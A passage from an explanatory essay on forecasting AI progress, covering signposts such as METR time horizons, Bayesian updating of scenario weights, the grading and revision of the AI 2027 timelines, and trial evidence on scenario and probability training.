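| Time between a developer's last three major models | Each gap at least 20 percent shorter than the one before | End of 2028 | Automated research speeds itself up |

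The 80-hour threshold in the top row lies between two projections from METR's 27-hour figure of November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the recent pace, it should reach about 100 hours by July 2027. If doublings take seven months again, it should reach about 60 hours. A 40-hour threshold would barely help the forecaster distinguish the scenarios, because the horizon would probably pass it in both. If METR changes its tasks before July, only a model it has run on both the old and new tasks should count.

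The last signpost is weaker, because a company can shorten the gaps by releasing smaller improvements. It would need support from a measure that marketing decisions don't affect.

### Updating the weights with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns a result into new weights. Multiply each scenario's old weight by the chance of the result under that scenario, then divide by the total of these products for all the scenarios:

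new weight = (old weight × chance of the result) / total

Suppose a forecaster assigns 40 percent probability each to the recent pace and the old seven-month pace, and keeps 20 percent for unlisted futures. Time-horizon measurements have wide error ranges, so the forecaster allows for a misleading result under either pace.

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of reaching 80 hours | New weight if it does | New weight if it does not |
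|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 40% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| Old pace returns | 40% | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Something unlisted | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The last row partly addresses Shell's objection that no list is complete. Its 50 percent reflects ignorance rather than an estimate, but it lets the group see from the weights when the whole set is failing. If three signposts in a row produced results that had only a 10 percent chance under each listed scenario, the weight of "something unlisted" would rise from 20 to about 97 percent, and the group would need new scenarios.

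People usually update too little. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised experts, the open-minded ones moved about 59 percent as far as Bayes' rule required, and those attached to one big idea moved only 19 percent as far. In the example, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the recent pace from 40 to 64 percent, but the open-minded experts would raise it to about 54 percent and the others to about 45. It therefore helps to write down the new weights before the result is known.

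Forecasters can also update too much by counting the same evidence twice. If two independent results are each four times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one, together they multiply the odds of the fast scenario relative to the slow one by 16. But if the second result is a benchmark score for the same model on similar software tasks, the correct factor is much closer to four. Scoblic and Tetlock compare a varied cluster of questions to a diversified set of investments, in which no single item can do too much damage.

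### Triggers and independent checks

A trigger is a signpost that commits an organisation to act or to review its plans. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions when AI can autonomously complete software projects of several weeks, or when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither trigger passes the clairvoyance test as written, because people could argue about what "autonomously" and "substantially" mean. The 80-hour signpost could make the first more precise, since 80 hours is two working weeks, but an employer who needs reliable work should use a success rate higher than 50 percent.

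Different decisions need different triggers. According to Sarma and colleagues, safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs and productivity. This is presumably because waiting does more harm when a new capability could help attackers than when jobs change gradually. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s.

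They want independent institutions to compare influential forecasting models with events, and also to challenge the models' main assumptions and vary the inputs, as happens with climate and economic models. These institutions should not depend on the organisations whose futures are being forecast. So far, bloggers and the forecasters themselves have done much of this work, including for the best-known AI scenario.

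### AI 2027 against events

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which he anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step and the use of more compute to run them. He overestimated how much AI would be used for persuasion. The story's successes are impressive, but a fair test of the method would also include scenarios from 2021 that people have forgotten because their predictions were wrong.

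In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario is detailed and includes many numbers, so people can check it long before it ends. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

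| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72 | 74.5 percent |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | Reached by October |
| Leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months ahead |

The project found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario's year of rapid progress, 2027, began about 21 months after publication and ended after about 33. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives a simple new forecast of 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected a further delay, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because compute and staff would grow more slowly.

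The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65 percent figure weights each category of prediction equally. The median of the individual predictions was 84 percent, because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Using 84 percent would bring the rapid progress forward by 7 to 12 months. The authors had defensible reasons for weighting the categories equally, since they care more about capability than compute, but they made that choice while grading their own work. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario.

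Part of the shortfall came from misjudging the starting point. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

A good scorecard also specifies what would change its verdicts, which makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people at most work, by 2027. It rated three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

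### The critique of the timeline model

*AI 2027* had a separate model for estimating when AI would automate coding. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this model, especially a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fastest scenario. Under this rule, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one day. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on evidence about current models.

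The authors accepted some criticisms and acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared. When they later graded their forecast, they found that time horizons at 80 percent success had grown 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the actual model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had disagreed with the other contributors from the start and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long.

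Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August 2026 the more basic weakness that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They also accepted that people strongly disagree about how much less time each doubling should take than the last, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, which they preferred.

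### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors changed their dates several times. The table keeps the milestones separate, because news reports often mix them up.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI automates coding | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Early 2026 | AI automates coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI automates coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
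| August 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The December dates are central values from a new model. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article by a Japanese technology editor, the model took more account of physical limits such as power, chips and construction time. Critics treated the later dates as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who thought people were beginning to recognise the "enormous inertia" of the real world. But the trend reversed within months, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

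The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now thought that AI that could replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

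The 1.7 combines METR's 1.9-fold speed-up with its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Both inputs are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR got speeds between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent, its effect would range from about 1.1 to 2.5. If AI caused half of the increase, as Tadepalli's estimate roughly implies, a speed of 1.9 would give an effect of 1.45. With an effect near the low end of these estimates, the acceleration would be much closer to the scenario's and might not be ahead of it at all.

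The right size for the update depends on how strongly this evidence favours an early date. Suppose a forecaster had given a 25 percent chance to such an AI arriving in 2027 and raised it to 60 percent. To justify that increase under Bayes' rule, METR's findings would have to be 4.5 times as likely if the AI arrives that year as if it doesn't. That is plausible if the acceleration is real and comes mostly from AI, but much less so if Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors.

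Other signposts from the project were mixed in 2026. The scenario projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by the end of July. But the central run of the original model projected that AI would complete 120-hour tasks, about three working weeks, at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. By the rough conversion used earlier, METR's 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success is only about 9 hours at 80 percent. Even if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would not reach 120 hours until around the start of 2028. *AI 2027* was therefore about a year ahead of events on one measure and behind them on two others. Unreleased models may be closer to the scenario, but outsiders can't check this.

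The new forecast will also be hard to score. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone roughly as when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers for a team of the world's best people. No company is likely to announce such a preference. A better signpost for the end of 2027 would be that a leading developer has halved its human research staff while still improving its models at least as fast as before.

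The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) needs a different kind of test. It describes a path on which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and people hand over control to AI in 2040. Critics object that it mixes forecast and recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the group wants a handover in 2040 or merely considers it the best they can realistically hope for. They also think it takes a race between the two countries too much for granted and neglects domestic politics. Since the group wrote it as a plan, the lack of an agreement would not refute it. Its signposts should instead track the conditions the plan needs, such as whether inspectors can verify how each country uses its chips.

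### Whether scenario work helps

Good scores for a few AI scenarios wouldn't show that writing scenarios improves decisions. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 works and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. It identified only one empirical study that concretely measured the effect on an organisation's performance. In 2001, Phelps and colleagues found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. But this doesn't establish that scenarios caused the profits, because well-run companies may be more likely both to write scenarios and to make money.

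Studies of individual learning are somewhat more encouraging. In one, participants rated their communication skills more highly after a scenario project. In another, managers and others involved with a Californian water agency understood the challenges of climate change better after workshops that used scenario methods. Neither study shows that anyone made a better decision. The European Environment Agency found no study that followed organisations afterwards to see whether scenario analysis had made their strategies more robust.

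In a later randomised trial of a narrower benefit, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) assigned people to about 45 minutes of scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught them to generate more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid incoherent stories. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. In the first year, 85 questions closed, including one on whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

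The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always guessing 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows simple averages of the scores for people who worked alone, saw others' forecasts or worked in teams, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
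|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training improved accuracy overall, but most of the benefit came in the first week, when forecasters knew least about each question. Probability training improved accuracy more and continued to help after the first week. The trial is good evidence that practice with alternative futures can improve short-range forecasts. It did not test multi-day scenario exercises, decades-long horizons or the quality of decisions.

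Later research also supported probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training to reduce errors in probability judgements improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments. An organisation that already plans to spend several days on scenarios would need little extra time to add such training before asking anyone to put probabilities on its signposts.
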